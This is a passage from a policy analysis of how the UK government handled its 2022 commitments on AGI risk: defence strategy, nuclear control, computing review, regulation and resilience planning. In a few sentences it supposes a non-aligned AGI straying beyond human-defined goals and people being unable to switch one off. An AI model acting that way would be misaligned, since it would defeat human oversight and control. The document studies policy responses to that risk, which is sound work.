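The ministry did not say in either passage which risks it considered existential. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it discussed new weapons of mass destruction, disinformation that could paralyse national decision-making, and conflicts that escalate at machine speed. In each case, people use AI against one another or lose control of a crisis. The ministry also wrote that AI, as an enabling technology, "is not itself a threat". That is hard to reconcile with the National AI Strategy, in which the government had worried about "unsafe future versions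 of the technology itself".

A UK Ministry of Defence diagram of how much freedom AI systems have puts general AI at the top of the scale, with systems that make independent decisions "within human-defined goals". But a non-aligned AGI might not stay within those goals. The ministry's warning shows that it took seriously the possibility that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence that the ministry was worried about AGI escaping human control.

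The ministry promised that human political control of nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. *Future Proof*, by Toby Ord and his co-authors, had gone further and called for AI to be kept out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether. Under the ministry's promise, the prime minister could still rely on a program's warning of incoming missiles when deciding how to respond, and human control might not be much protection if that warning was wrong.

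In the companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence listed more familiar problems: bias, unclear responsibility, unpredictable behaviour, unintended consequences, effects on staff and the right form of human control. It compared AI to electricity, arguing that engineers planning a major system would not normally begin by debating whether electricity made it unsafe, but would address that during design and testing. The ministry thought limits set at the start would be arbitrary and soon out of date.

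This approach relies on finding problems in time to fix them, which is sensible when planning software that predicts when a truck will need repairs but less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. An ethics panel that included Tabitha Goldstaub of the AI Council had advised on the ministry's principles but had no part in the policy on AI safety.

The policy did partly meet another request in *Future Proof*, for a definition of autonomous weapons that did not require near-human intelligence. Under the policy, any weapon that could "identify, select and attack targets" without appropriate human involvement was unacceptable. A fairly simple drone could meet that description. But the ministry kept the freedom to decide what was appropriate in each case, and it argued that a ship might need defences that fire faster than a person can react.

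The defence strategy's four immediate priorities were better data, a new Defence AI Centre, the approach to responsible use, and plans for developing the technology. Existential risk was not among them. Each part of the organisation had six months, until mid-December 2022, to respond to the strategy. By the end of that year the ministry had a plan to study the gravest risks but had not published any results.

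### Computing power

The government made the most visible progress on its commitment to review research infrastructure, although much of this came from its separate promise to review the country's general computing needs within six months. By July 2022, DCMS had launched its Future of Compute review and the Turing Institute had led a study of what AI researchers needed. The review's final report came out in March 2023, a year late.

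The UK government said that the review would lead to a long-term plan for computing. A general review might show how many processors universities needed for drug discovery and climate modelling. For its safety assessment, the Office for AI also needed to know which experiments on dangerous AI behaviour were impossible without better machines, and whether the same machines would help someone build a more dangerous system. There is no public evidence that officials had answered those questions by the end of 2022.

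### Rules for real risks

On the same day as the Action Plan, ministers published the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). They proposed a set of principles for AI in every sector, which existing regulators would interpret for themselves. The principles would have no legal force at first, and regulators would consider guidance or voluntary measures before anything stricter. According to Hansard's *AI* (2022), ministers told Parliament that a commitment to let AI companies "innovate, grow, and flourish" was central to the approach.

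In the paper, the government asked regulators to concentrate on serious problems "rather than hypothetical or low risks". AGI was still hypothetical, so a regulator with a limited budget would have had good reason to ignore it. Ten months earlier, however, ministers had said they took the risk from AGI seriously.

The two positions can be consistent, but only if somebody in central government is watching for AGI. The medicines regulator could then deal with faulty diagnostic software, and would have no good reason to delay a cancer test because of a speculative danger in another field.

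The proposals were also poorly suited to general-purpose systems, because the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. If a company built a program that could write software, give medical advice and arrange loans, the health regulator might examine the medical advice and the financial regulator the loans. Neither would have to assess what the whole system could do or whether its makers could control it.

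Officials recognised that existing law left gaps. They wrote that the country should prepare for "future risks", and wrote about encouraging developers to prioritise safety and robustness. They mentioned large language models, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, but focused on how to protect existing rights when companies trained these models on material from the web.

The white paper on regulation was first due in early 2022. In July ministers postponed it to later that year, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it in March 2023 as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

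### Extreme risks in general

Outside pressure on the government came mostly through a wider debate about national emergencies. Lord Rees and the parliamentary group for future generations had helped to bring about the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. Witnesses at its session on risks from technology included Simon Beard of CSER and Stephen Cave, who ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

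It had also received written evidence on what counts as an extreme risk. Whittlestone and Hobson, in *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, included both global catastrophes and existential risks in the term. They emphasised that such risks are systemic and depend on political, technological and environmental conditions. A list of separate disasters can miss this. For example, a fault in one AI system might be a nuisance if a single bank used it, but an emergency if hospitals, power companies and most other banks also relied on it.

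The peers wanted an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a government chief risk officer. The officer's post resembled one Ord had proposed, though the peers were concerned with risks of every kind. Ministers could have accepted the idea without taking any view on AGI.

The government replied in 2022, while it was still preparing its National Resilience Strategy, so the finished document is a better guide to what it accepted. CSER, Ord and CLTR had all made submissions for the strategy, which also mattered for AI because the government had said that part of it would deal with keeping up with threats from technology.

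The government published the result on 19 December 2022 under a different name, the UK Government Resilience Framework. Its main chapters, on risk, responsibility, partnerships, communities, investment and skills, explained how the government, councils, businesses and the public should prepare for emergencies, whatever the cause. They did not include the promised review of emerging technologies.

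The Framework included some of what the peers and researchers had wanted. Ministers would appoint a Head of Resilience and make an annual statement to Parliament on national risks, which MPs could use to ask about AI. But the new post was weaker than the chief risk officer Ord had proposed, who could have held a minister to account for AI risk. The Framework also included no equivalent of his proposed AI unit or independent institute.

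Better general emergency planning could help in an AI disaster. If an AI system disabled the electricity grid, hospitals would need generators whether or not anyone had foreseen the cause. But generators would not prevent the failure, and recovery might be impossible if people could not switch off an AGI.

### Why so little happened

Ministers attached no budget to any of the commitments, and without new posts, an official would have had to do the horizon scanning alongside other work. The government could have afforded a small team if a minister had pressed for one. *Future Proof* had put the cost of tracking AI progress at £600,000 a year, about half of one per cent of the £117 million that the Treasury found for doctoral centres.

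Political turmoil only partly explains the delays. The country had three prime ministers in 2022, and both the science minister, George Freeman, and the digital minister, Chris Philp, resigned on 7 July. But Kwarteng and Dorries, who had signed the strategy, stayed at BEIS and DCMS until 6 September, almost a year after its publication. The earlier of the two published deadlines for horizon scanning passed in March, months before Johnson's government collapsed. The white paper also missed its first deadline before the resignations. The turmoil better explains the white paper's second delay, since the ministers who had promised it for the end of the year were no longer in those jobs.

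The preference for light regulation probably did more to slow the work, although the two were compatible. Horizon scanning places no burden on companies, and a minister who dislikes rules has a particular reason to want early warning of when they might become necessary. The difficulty was a lack of time and attention. The Action Plan lists seven projects as work by the Office for AI, alone or with others. Two were about master's courses, two were research on how businesses sell or adopt AI, and the other three were the regulation paper, the AI Standards Hub and a grant for international research on data justice. Long-term risk had to compete with all of these, and most of them gave ministers something to announce.

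Officials may have spent less time on AGI because they doubted it would arrive soon, if at all. GCHQ had called general intelligence in computers science fiction in 2021, and ChatGPT, 2022's most famous evidence to the contrary, came out only on 30 November. An official who expected AGI in 2070, if ever, could reasonably have worked on visas first. But nobody in government seems to have said publicly in 2022 that the risk was not worth studying, and the Ministry of Defence used the word "existential". Doubt is therefore a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence for it. James Phillips, the former Downing Street adviser, later complained of the same lack of attention but did not show what caused it.

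The strongest explanation is that horizon scanning had a deadline, but no particular body was responsible for it and its output was not defined. Three other commitments in the same pillar of the strategy each required a particular body to produce something outsiders would recognise. By the end of January 2022, the CDEI had published its assurance roadmap, the Central Digital and Data Office had published its transparency standard, and DCMS had announced the pilot of the Standards Hub.

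The Office for AI was responsible for the white paper and still delivered it a year late, so having a named owner did not guarantee success. But the paper's absence was obvious, and officials published an interim paper and a new date. By contrast, no minister seems to have had to explain what had happened to the horizon scanning.

### Did the passage give officials a mandate?

On a more favourable view, the AGI passage mattered later because it made it acceptable for officials to work on a subject that many people still found embarrassing. In 2023 the government created a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute, and hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Civil servants who wanted to move quickly could have pointed out that the government had already committed in a command paper to taking AGI seriously.

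One piece of evidence from 2022 suggests that the passage had some effect inside government. Just after the sentence on AGI in the governance pillar, the government had written that it must "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats". Nine months later, the Ministry of Defence used the same words and followed them with its reference to existential risks. Two departments are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently.

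The match does not show who copied whom. The ministry was already preparing its strategy in September 2021, so its officials could have supplied the phrase to the Office for AI. One person could also have worked on both documents. If the ministry did copy the phrase, then within a year the passage had helped a second department write about the most extreme risks. That effect would be real but small, since the ministry was still only planning studies.

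The link between the strategy's mention of AGI and the government's actions in 2023 is weaker. By then ChatGPT had made advanced AI hard for governments to ignore, and there was a new prime minister, so ministers might have acted the same way if the strategy had never mentioned AGI. Better evidence would be a request for staff or money in which officials cited the passage, or an account from someone who had used it to win an argument in Whitehall, but neither seems to be public.
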